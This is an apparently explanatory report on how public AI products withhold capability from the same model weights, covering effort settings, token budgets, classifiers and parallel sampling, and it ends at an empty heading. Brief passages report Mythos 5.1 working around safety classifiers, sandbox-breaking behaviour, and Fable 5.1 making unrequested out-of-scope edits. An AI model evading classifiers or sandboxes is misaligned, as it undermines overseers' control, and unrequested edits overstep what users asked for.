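# Capability withheld from public products that are built on the same model

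## From model weights to a public product

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. The company that trains a model can run it in many ways, and the version it offers to the public is often not the one that performs best. A public product may give the model less time on a problem, show it less of the user's documents or give it simpler software to work with, and it may have filters that block some kinds of work entirely. Users then see less than the model can do. Companies also keep some stronger models to themselves, a separate practice that people often confuse with limiting a public product.

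### Weights, tokens and compute

Training a model means adjusting its weights, usually many billions of numbers, until it predicts text well. After training, the weights stay fixed. The computer uses them to answer each question, but doing so does not change them. Two products use the same model in the strict sense only if they share the same weights.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an unusually clear example in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted, and relaxes some safeguards for them. In this report, a configuration is one way of running a model, defined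 by its effort setting, number of attempts, context limit, tools, instructions and filters.

Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A model makes a new pass through its weights for each token it writes, so longer answers, or longer reasoning before an answer, use more computation. Engineers call this inference compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. Customers pay for it by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer page lists the company's strongest general model at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 each cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

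A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a few hundred programming problems with automatic tests. A score applies to a particular configuration of a model, although people quote it as if it applied to the model in general. The same weights score differently with more thinking time or with a filter active, and Anthropic notes in its system card which of the two configurations it tested each time.

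The same weights can reach people by three routes. In a consumer app, such as ChatGPT or claude.ai, the user pays nothing or a flat monthly fee, and the company chooses most of the configuration. Through an API, the paid interface developers use to send requests directly to a model, the customer pays for each token and sets much more of the configuration. The company's own staff also use the model, limited by how much computing the company is willing to allocate. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, one Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 AI agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system. Fable 5.2 is on public sale, so an outsider with enough money could try the same thing, though almost certainly not on a flat-fee subscription. Some filters evidently apply to internal use as well, because Anthropic caught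 rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers while monitoring its staff's use of the model.

### The path of one request

Suppose a subscriber pastes a long program into a chat app and asks why it crashes. Products usually handle the request in roughly the following order, though some run a safety check first.

The app checks the subscriber's plan and how much of the allowance is left. This check can block a user from the model entirely or for some hours. Developers face the same kind of check, with exact limits. OpenAI does not offer Astra on the free tier of its API. Customers on the lowest paid tier may send 500 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute, while the highest tier allows 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens.

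Next, a model is chosen by the user, by default, or by software that sorts requests by difficulty. If it is a smaller model, the user loses whatever only the larger one could do, and no setting will restore it. The choice depends on cost and speed as well as ability. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) notes that Anthropic still recommends a cheaper model, Opus 5.5, for everyday tasks, although Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 beat it on nearly every test the company ran.

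The app then places its own text, called the system prompt, before the user's question. Users normally do not see this text, which sets the tone, lists the available tools and lays down rules. An instruction to be brief or cautious can make the model leave out detail it would otherwise have given. But Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. Developers who use the API do not get the app's instructions and write their own.

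An effort setting accompanies the question and controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Astra's API has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. At a low level, the model can miss errors that it would have caught by thinking longer.

The bundle must now fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Astra's window is 1,050,000 tokens through the API, or nearly 800,000 words, but an app can set a lower limit on the same model. If the program, the instructions and the earlier conversation exceed the limit, the app has to drop or summarise something, and the bug may be in the part it dropped.

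The model then thinks, writing tokens for its own use to try out explanations and check them before it writes anything for the user. A token budget limits this thinking, and when the budget runs out, the model either answers from unfinished reasoning or does not answer at all. Astra's API limits each response to 128,000 tokens, including thinking.

Thinking alone may not be enough to fix a crashing program. If the product supplies tools, the model can write a command, and the surrounding software, called the scaffold, runs it and returns the result. The model then continues from there, often for many rounds. Astra's API supports web search, a code interpreter, a command shell and control of a computer's screen, among other tools. Without a shell, a model can suggest a repair but can't run the program to check whether the repair works.

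A safety classifier, which is separate from the model, may check the request or the answer as it is generated. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when Fable 5.2's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The user then loses the stronger model's help on that request, which can happen even when the question is innocent. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and acknowledged that its classifiers would still block some harmless uses. A question about why a program crashes is more likely to be blocked than one about a poem, because many bugs that cause crashes are also security holes.

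Finally, the app usually shows one answer from a single attempt. Because a model picks each token partly at random, a second run on the same problem can succeed where the first failed, so a user who gets only one run loses the benefit of choosing among several.

Most of these losses leave some trace that an attentive user could find, such as a notice or a menu setting, but Anthropic once planned one that would not. When the company launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced in the system card that in a narrow set of cases it would reduce the model's help with developing frontier AI models without telling the user. The commentator thezvi lists the methods in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. They included rewriting the request and adding "steering vectors", numbers that shift the model's internal signals while it runs. Neither of these methods changes the weights. After heavy criticism, Anthropic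 reversed the decision within 48 hours, and it revised the card to describe a fallback to an Opus model instead.

### The within-model gap

The within-model gap is the difference between what the best known configuration of a model achieves and what a given public product on the same weights achieves. For a set of tasks T, with S as the score on those tasks, it comes to

gap(product, T) = S(best known configuration, T) − S(product, T).

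The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, highlighted a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

Under this definition, the gap depends on the task. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 should write equally good wedding speeches, but on attacking computer systems the gap between them may cover most of the scale. The gap also depends on the product, so a model that runs in a free app, a paid app and an API has at least three gaps. The word "known" matters because nobody can be sure of having found the best way to run a model. Elicitation, the researchers' term for drawing out a model's best performance, has no natural end. A measured gap is therefore a lower bound on the distance between the product and what the weights could do, and it can widen after release if somebody finds a better scaffold,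 even though the product hasn't changed.

When a classifier sends a request to Opus 4.8, the answer comes from different weights, but the lost capability still counts toward Fable's gap. This is because the gap is measured against the whole product as users experience it, including requests it passes to other systems.

### Three cases that are easy to confuse

| What differs | Example | Within-model gap? |
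|---|---|---|
| Only the configuration; the weights are identical | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Yes |
| The weights, because a sibling had further or different training | A helpful-only variant; GPT-6 Cyber beside GPT-6 Astra | Not in the strict sense |
| The whole model, which the company has not released | Anthropic's internal "Model 4" beside Mythos 5.2 | No |

A missing ability falls within the gap if the company could restore it tomorrow by changing how it runs the public model, but not if the company would have to swap in other weights.

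OpenAI's Daybreak programme serves security professionals through two tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, published by OpenAI, explains that the Blue tier gives approved defenders the company's general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that Sol refuses some requests even without the outer guardrails, such as attempts to break into live systems. Those refusals come from the model itself, so changing the filters around it does not remove them. For customers who need more, the Red tier offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and then trained further. The extra capability a Blue customer gets from Sol therefore comes from the same model that ordinary Sol users have, while a Red customer's comes partly from new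 training.

OpenAI repeated the pattern in November with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find exploitable flaws in software. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, the company says the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". If that is right, Astra never had the extra skill.

This report leaves out sibling models because a score from one set of weights cannot establish how another would have scored. A helpful-only variant, which a company trains to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse harmful ones, probably has much the same knowledge as the public version, and its scores are good evidence of what the public weights contain. That evidence is indirect, though, because different training can change skill as well as willingness, in either direction.

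With unreleased models the mistake is larger and easier to make, because companies use them internally alongside the public ones. The evaluation group METR recently estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9. According to thezvi's post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that estimate refers to Model 4, while Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are versions of an earlier "Model 3". The figure is therefore not evidence that Anthropic sells a much reduced version of what its staff use. According to the same post, METR also tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Thezvi thinks it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model on purpose, to stay below a threshold in its safety policy, but he offers no direct evidence of the motive. Even if he is right, the early version is a sibling of Fable 5.2, and no change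 of settings would give Fable 5.2 users its extra ability.

### What "withheld" covers

Companies sometimes keep a configuration of a model entirely internal. Anthropic describes the Mythos 5.1 in its tests as having no safeguards, and the Mythos 5.1 that vetted customers receive as having certain safeguards relaxed. These descriptions are slightly hard to reconcile, but the tested configuration was most likely less restricted than any available to customers.

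More often the capability is on sale and costs more. Fable 5.2 comes with every paid Claude subscription, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On the API the price can climb within a single model. OpenAI doubles Astra's input price for the whole request once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, so reading a prompt of 900,000 tokens costs $18 where the ordinary rate would make it $9. That prompt is also larger than the lowest paid tier's allowance for a full minute, which means that a new customer may have the long context window on paper and be unable to fill it. (Extra money does not always buy ability. The "fast mode" of Fable 5.2 doubles the price for output up to 2.5 times faster.)

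A company may also reserve a configuration for vetted users through a trusted access programme. Mythos is the clearest example. OpenAI ran a similar scheme for an earlier model, and its *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* explains that approved defenders meet fewer refusals from the company's classifiers. Large companies that subscribe to Claude Enterprise, however, can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code, without joining the cybersecurity vetting programme. They can use the unrestricted model to find flaws in their own software, but they cannot ask it anything else.

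Other capability is available to every paying customer but switched off by default. A developer who sends Astra a bare question gets the default effort and no command shell, because the API supplies tools only when the developer requests them. It is debatable whether this capability is "withheld", since nobody has refused the customer anything. But for a user who never opens the settings, the result is much the same as a refusal, so a survey of what most people receive has to count it.

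## Reasoning effort settings and token budgets

GPT-6 Astra has five reasoning effort levels, and it uses medium, the second lowest, when a developer doesn't choose one. Every paying API customer can select the three higher levels. How much a request loses by not using them varies a great deal from task to task, because some tasks benefit more than others from longer thinking.

### Thinking in tokens

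A model makes one pass through its weights per token, so if it has to answer at once, a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one. Asked for 47 × 68 with no room for working, the model must write the first digit of 3,196 before it has added anything up. With room, it can write that 47 × 60 is 2,820 and 47 × 8 is 376, then add the two. This helps because the model reads its own earlier tokens each time it computes the next one. Strong models can do this multiplication either way, but they need room for working to handle a long proof or a subtle bug.

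Models learn to use scratch paper well in a late stage of training called reinforcement learning. The developer lets the model attempt problems with checkable answers and adjusts the weights towards whatever produced correct ones. This tends to lengthen the thinking, because longer working is right more often, and the developer can push back by charging for length. In simplified form, training then maximises

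reward = correctness − λ × (thinking tokens),

where λ is the price of each token. The developer blog Lushbinary describes what happened when Meta trained its Muse Spark model under a penalty of this kind. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model at first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then led to "thought compression", and the model learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens.

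Training therefore determines much of a model's token use before any customer chooses a setting. *Life After Llama*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, compares Muse Spark with two rivals on a composite of ten benchmarks. Muse Spark scored 52 using about 59 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 at its max setting scored 53 using roughly 158 million, and GPT-5.4 scored 57 using 116 million.

The effort setting builds on this trained habit. The developer trains the model to think for longer or shorter depending on the setting. The model still ends its thinking on its own, so it may think at length about a hard problem on low effort and answer an easy one quickly on max.

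The software around the model enforces a token budget by stopping the run at the limit, whatever the model is doing. Low effort usually still produces a finished answer, but a tight budget may not. The two controls can also conflict. A developer who sets max effort but allows only 5,000 tokens may well get a worse result than one who sets low effort, because the model starts a long argument and runs out of tokens before finishing it.

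Limits on time or on the number of turns also act as token budgets, since a model can write only so much in fifteen minutes. Anthropic found that scores on earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, depended heavily on timeouts, and that version 4.0 largely fixed this by allowing more time.

### Astra's five effort levels

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers, has scored Astra at every reasoning effort level. Its Intelligence Index combines the results of several benchmarks into one score. The company has revised the index since Astra's release on 3 September 2026, so old and new scores shouldn't be compared directly. Astra scored 53 at max and 50 at medium on the old scale, and 57 and 52 on version 5.0, which is built from nine evaluations. The gap between the two settings is therefore 3 points on the old scale and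 5 on the new one, but comparing the old medium score with the new max score would give a gap of 7.

All the scores below are from Artificial Analysis and use the new scale. The token column counts all the tokens Astra generated over the whole index, including thinking.

| Effort level | Index score | Minutes per task | Output tokens (millions) | Seconds before the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
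| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 | 36.7 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 | 96.5 |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 | 200.4 |

Going from low to high effort adds 12 points and takes 2.6 times as long, while going from high to max adds 2 points and takes another 2.4 times as long. That is a gain of about 9 points per doubling of time up to high, and about 1.6 from high to max. Of the first 12 points, 9 come from the step from low to medium. The step from high to xhigh adds nothing visible, although the index is rounded to whole points, which could hide a small improvement.

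At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, the output alone for one run of the index costs about $515 at low, $1,280 at high and $2,715 at max. The last two points, gained between high and max, therefore cost more than the whole run at high. A person in a chat window would notice the wait first, since the answer begins after six seconds at medium and after more than three minutes at max.

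By the definition in the previous section, a developer on the default setting has a gap of at least 5 points on this index, and one who chose low effort to save money has a gap of 14. Low effort is still reasonable value. On the old scale, Artificial Analysis found that, at each of Astra's effort levels, no other model it had tested scored higher for the same cost or less.

The times are less stable than the scores. In another set of measurements from Artificial Analysis, the scores were identical, but a task took 3.6 minutes at low and 22.2 at max. OpenAI's servers were producing fewer tokens per second in that set. The relative increases were similar, with a task taking 2.7 times as long at high as at low, and 2.3 times as long at max as at high.

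Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* is an exception. It gives Astra a score of 45 with reasoning switched off, two points above its score at low effort, on 12 million output tokens. Perhaps the model wrote out its reasoning in the visible answer because it could not reason privately, which would explain why it wrote more than it did at low effort. The entry lists no speed and a price of zero, so it is weak evidence.

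Other models also gain little from their top settings. On GDPval-AA, which uses judges' comparisons of work on professional tasks to produce chess-style ratings, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-5.5 at 1,769 on xhigh and 1,755 on high. With that 14-point difference, work done at xhigh would win about 52 of 100 comparisons with work done at high.

### When more effort lowers the score

The highest effort setting is not always the best one. Anthropic normally reports benchmark results at max effort, averaged over five trials, but for FrontierCode it put forward a medium-effort score for Claude Fable 5.1. FrontierCode, made by Cognition, has 150 programming tasks drawn from real changes to open-source projects. For each task, the model gets a copy of the project and a description of one problem, and produces a finished change without human help. The change is then graded using automatic tests and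 a set of quality criteria.

On the fuller version of the benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 63.6% at medium effort and did worse at high, xhigh and max. Fable 5 kept improving as effort rose and reached 64.9% at xhigh. On the smaller main set, the best scores were 50.9% for Fable 5.1 and 53.5% for Fable 5. Without the effort levels, these scores would suggest that Anthropic's newer model was slightly worse at programming.

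Anthropic traced the decline to a rule about scope. FrontierCode rewards changes that a project's maintainers could accept as they stand, so it fails any change to a file outside the task, even a correct and useful one. At higher effort, Fable 5.1 occasionally made small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file or editing a documentation page. Its pass rate on the correctness criteria kept rising with effort.

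Whether this counts as lost ability depends on the user. A maintainer who reviews dozens of changes a week will want small ones, while somebody working alone may welcome the updated documentation. For a product that has to produce tidy changes, the best known configuration of Fable 5.1 used a middling effort setting, and a customer who paid for max would have had worse results. The remedy may be simple, since stray edits became less common when Anthropic added an instruction to be brief and avoid unnecessary comments. The company left that instruction out of its published scores to keep to the official test.

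### The UK AI Security Institute's study of budgets

Going from the lowest to the highest effort level usually increases the amount of thinking by a factor of five or so, while a token budget can vary by a factor of hundreds. The most thorough measurement of the effect of varying the budget is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks.

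Their main experiment tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. For two hacking benchmarks, the researchers reused results that the institute had collected earlier under nearly the same rules. Those results added six more models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

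The researchers set effort and token limits separately. They fixed effort at high for OpenAI's models and xhigh for Anthropic's, and limited thinking to 16,000 tokens per model call. Each run, which might contain hundreds of calls, had a total budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens, or up to 100 million for hacking. The budgets in the main experiment were between ten and several hundred times larger than the tighter limits used in published tests.

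A run that long doesn't fit in a context window. Whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary that the model had written, a technique called compaction. The model could also submit an answer, think again and submit another, up to 999 times. A separate model checked for loops and ended the run when it judged that three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

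Each model did each task ten times. In five runs, it was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it was told whether the answer was right or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned, and the run stopped at the first fully correct submission. The researchers call the second condition oracle feedback.

They then asked how each model would have done at every smaller budget. If run *i* ends with credited score *s*ᵢ and first reaches that score after κᵢ tokens, its score at a budget of *t* tokens is

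Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging the runs gives a curve of success rate against token budget. A run that solves its problem after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 1 million and as a success at 5 million.

The table below shows the gains from raising the largest published budget to the budget in the study, averaged over models and both feedback conditions. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. This calculation, based on the published figures, roughly adjusts for the large differences in starting budget.

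| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 expert mathematics problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
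| HealthBench Hard (100 medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose only slightly with extra tokens, but its token budget grew by barely a third. Over that range, scores rose almost as fast as on FrontierMath, although this estimate is shaky because the gain varied by about a point either way. On HealthBench, the budget grew more than 600-fold and scores barely changed. Gains also varied widely between models, by about 11 points either way on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. FrontierMath included only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 points.

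McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, at the end of the tested range, the score was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or less than about 0.3 points from the last doubling. On HealthBench, all six models were flat before they reached the usual 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, all six were still rising at 10 million, and on the institute's 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still rising at 50 million. The other hacking test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Three of the five models tested on it were still improving at the limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off near the bottom and Mythos Preview near the top.

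Results on Humanity's Last Exam fell in between. No model's performance flattened before the usual 64,000 tokens, and without feedback, five of the six flattened between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

The curves flatten mostly because the model starts repeating itself. In 92% to 100% of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the software ended the run for this reason with tokens left in the budget. The model had settled on an answer, and a larger budget would have produced the same one again. On TerminalBench, however, more than a third of the runs without feedback used all 10 million tokens. The flattening therefore partly reflects the simple scaffold used in the study. McFadyen and colleagues treat their gains as a lower bound and expect that a better scaffold could find more.

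The chance to resubmit helped everywhere. From the first submission to the best level reached, the gain was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, at 17.3 points, and smallest on FrontierMath, at 6.4. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench each gained a little over 14 points, and TerminalBench gained 10.4. Three or four submissions gave nearly all the gain on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, while Humanity's Last Exam went on improving for 12 or 13. (Running separate attempts side by side is another way to spend the same tokens, and the next section deals with it.)

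Feedback on whether an answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference. Which figure applies to a real user depends on whether anything can check the work. A programming tool can run the tests and report the failures, so a customer who lets it continue is in something like the feedback condition. A person who asks a chat app an obscure question about classical philology has no such check, so the figures without feedback are more realistic.

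Even those figures are generous, because the study credited a run if any of its submissions was correct, including one the model later abandoned, whereas a user normally sees one final answer. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. Crediting any correct submission also means that the study's curves can never go down, so a model that gets worse with more thinking, as Fable 5.1 did on FrontierCode, would show only a flat line.

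On most of the benchmarks, newer models tended to score higher at the largest budget. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares the models' ranking by release date with their ranking by score and runs from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to +1, when they match. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench τ was 0.87, which for six models means that the newer model scored higher in 14 of the 15 possible pairs. It was 0.94 on the hacking puzzles and 0.73 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on HealthBench.

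The steepness of the curves is a better test of how well newer models use extra tokens than the scores at the largest budget are, since newer models might simply be ahead at every budget. The evidence on steepness is more mixed. Once models had begun to solve tasks, newer ones gained faster per tenfold increase in tokens on the hacking puzzles (τ of 0.94), FrontierMath and TerminalBench (0.60 each). On the other three benchmarks, how new a model was had little or no relationship to how fast it gained. So newer models gain more from large budgets on the kinds of work that reward long effort. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

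The researchers also looked at where the improvement came from. Newer models solved problems that older ones never solved, and they solved problems within their reach more reliably. Token savings were less consistent, appearing on four of the six benchmarks in that analysis. If the pattern holds, a test or product with a small fixed token budget will miss more of each new generation's ability than of the previous one's. The newest models in the study came out in spring 2026, and nobody has published the same curves for Astra or Fable 5.1.

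Ordinary products don't allow anything close to this much spending. At Astra's list prices, 10 million tokens cost $100 if the model only reads them and $500 if it writes them all. The real bill would be lower, because a long run mostly rereads its own earlier text and OpenAI discounts repeated input by 90%. It would still be a lot to spend on one question from a subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee.

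Readers can rarely tell which part of the curve a published score comes from. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 announcements, system cards, papers and leaderboards that reported results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

### Muse Spark 1.3 and its top setting

If a high setting brings out abilities that a lower one doesn't, a company that tests its model for dangerous skills has to test that setting too. Meta seems to have faced this with Muse Spark 1.3. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that the model would go live in Meta's coding tool and API on 2 September 2026, and that the "max reasoning" version would follow soon, after additional safety testing.

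LiteLLM makes software that lets developers reach many companies' models through one interface. Its *Day 0 support* lists the reasoning levels that Muse Spark 1.3 accepted at launch (minimal, low, medium, high and xhigh) and adds that Meta had announced a max mode that was not yet available. The evidence for why the mode was delayed is Axios' account of what Meta told it. Meta's product page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, advertises max reasoning and does not mention a hold or a safety review.

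The missing setting mattered to customers because every score on that page for Muse Spark 1.3 was measured at max, which no customer could buy on launch day. The scores for the previous version, Muse Spark 1.2, were measured at xhigh. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the new model scored 75.4 and the old one 55.0, but it is unclear how much of the 20-point gain came from new weights and how much from extra thinking.

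Additional testing doesn't mean Meta had found a problem. Alexandr Wang, who runs the company's AI work, told Axios that Meta had not yet had to pause any work over safety. Earlier in the year, Meta had also run its own tests for chemical and biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks on Muse Spark Contemplating, a heavier mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that the extra reasoning left the model within the same risk thresholds as ordinary Muse Spark.

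Meta did this under its own policy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the main legal thresholds, in the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and the emerging British code, count only the computation used in training, not inference. A company can therefore raise a model's top effort setting without crossing any of them.

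## Many attempts at one problem, and the o3 runs on ARC-AGI

Instead of having the model think longer, a developer can also use extra computation for parallel sampling, which means running the same problem many times in parallel and then choosing or combining the answers. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. In the best-documented case, a December 2024 test of an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, increasing the attempts per puzzle from 6 to 1,024 cut the failures roughly in half.

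### Choosing among the answers

Suppose a model solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts, and one attempt has no influence on the next. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

success = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a 0.2 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct is 0.89. A user gets the full benefit only if a checker can pick out a correct attempt without error. Programming often comes close to this, because automatic tests can reject most bad answers. Even with a perfect checker, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of a correct answer.

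The formula describes one problem and can mislead when applied to an average over many. Suppose a model scores 20% on a benchmark. If it has a 20% chance of solving each problem, ten attempts with a perfect checker will raise its score to 89%. If it always solves one problem in five and never solves the others, ten attempts will leave its score at 20%. Real benchmarks fall between these cases, so the single-attempt score alone is not enough to predict the gain.

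Most questions have no checker. One substitute is a majority vote, in which the system returns whatever answer comes up most often. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance that a vote over five attempts gets it right is

success = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

At p = 0.6 the vote raises the success rate to 0.68, but at p = 0.4 it lowers it to 0.32. More attempts strengthen both effects, and with 101 the rates become about 0.98 and 0.02. These figures assume that all wrong attempts give the same answer. If each wrong attempt gave a different answer, two correct attempts would be enough to win, and five attempts at p = 0.4 would succeed about 66% of the time. Voting therefore works better on questions where wrong answers vary, such as long calculations, than on questions where a common misconception produces the same wrong answer.

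Developers can also ask a model to judge the attempts. The success rate is then the chance that at least one attempt is correct, multiplied by the chance that the judge picks a correct one when it is there. A judge that does so 70% of the time would reduce the 0.89 above to about 0.62. Past a certain point, improving the judge raises the success rate more than adding attempts does.

Another option is to have a model read all the attempts and write a new answer from them, which usually costs little compared with the attempts. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports costs for BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. With GLM-4.7-Flash, a small Chinese model, one attempt cost about 7 cents and took 183 seconds. Eight attempts cost 58 cents but took only 305 seconds because they ran at the same time. An AI agent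 that combined the eight results added 2 cents and 36 seconds, while a method based on summaries of each attempt added 20 cents and 92 seconds.

Eight attempts run in parallel cost about eight times as much as one, but the user waits less than twice as long. Parallel sampling is attractive for a premium product because the added wait is short, but its cost makes it hard to include in a flat monthly fee.

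### Pro, Deep Think and Heavy

Some companies sell this as a separate mode. OpenAI's Pro versions are the clearest example, because the company has described them in its safety documents. Its *GPT-5 System Card* says that ChatGPT offers the GPT-5 thinking model in a setting that uses parallel computation, called gpt-5-thinking-pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* (2026) likewise calls GPT-5.5 Pro "the same underlying model" in a parallel setting. By the strict definition, a subscriber who has GPT-5.5 without Pro has a within-model gap.

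People usually group Google's Deep Think and xAI's Grok Heavy with Pro, as modes that follow several lines of reasoning at once, but the evidence that they share weights with the ordinary product is weaker. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a post by thezvi, describes Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think as a runtime configuration of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If that is right, the same model scored 84.6% as Deep Think and 77.1% as Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, a gap of 7.5 points. For Heavy, shared weights are an assumption. Meta's Contemplating mode for Muse Spark uses a related approach.

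OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports enough scores for both GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Pro to show where the extra computation helps. Judging by OpenAI's accounts of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, these two models probably share weights too. OpenAI ran both at the highest effort available, except on ARC-AGI-2, where it ran Pro at the second-highest setting.

| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro | Difference (points) |
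|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 65.8% | 77.9% | 12.1 |
| GDPval (professional tasks), clear wins over human experts | 49.8% | 60.0% | 10.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with search and code | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 86.2% | 90.5% | 4.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 34.5% | 36.6% | 2.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) | 52.9% | 54.2% | 1.3 |
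| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.4% | 93.2% | 0.8 |

Many attempts can help on BrowseComp because separate web searches turn up different pages, and a correct answer is much easier to recognise than to find. The model already scored near the top on the science questions, so it had little room to improve. The 1.3-point difference on ARC-AGI-2 amounts to between one and two of the 120 puzzles, which could easily be luck.

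The customer pays for this whether it helps or not. Output tokens cost $168 per million for Pro and $14 for Thinking. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts the cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle at $15.72 for Pro and $1.90 for Thinking, so Pro cost about eight times as much for a score roughly one point higher.

Customers can build a rough version of Pro by sending the question to the ordinary model several times and asking a model to pick the best response. This won't exactly match OpenAI's method, partly because the API hides the model's private reasoning, so the judge sees only finished answers. Asking for a short account of the reasoning in each attempt gives the judge more information. The within-model gap is therefore smaller than it appears for API customers without Pro, as long as they are willing to write the extra software and pay for the attempts.

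Parallel modes also complicate safety testing. For GPT-5, OpenAI treated the ordinary thinking model's safety results as a good guide to the parallel setting and did not repeat the tests there. It generally took the same approach with GPT-5.5, but tested Pro separately where it judged that the parallel setting could materially change the risk.

### The o3-preview runs of December 2024

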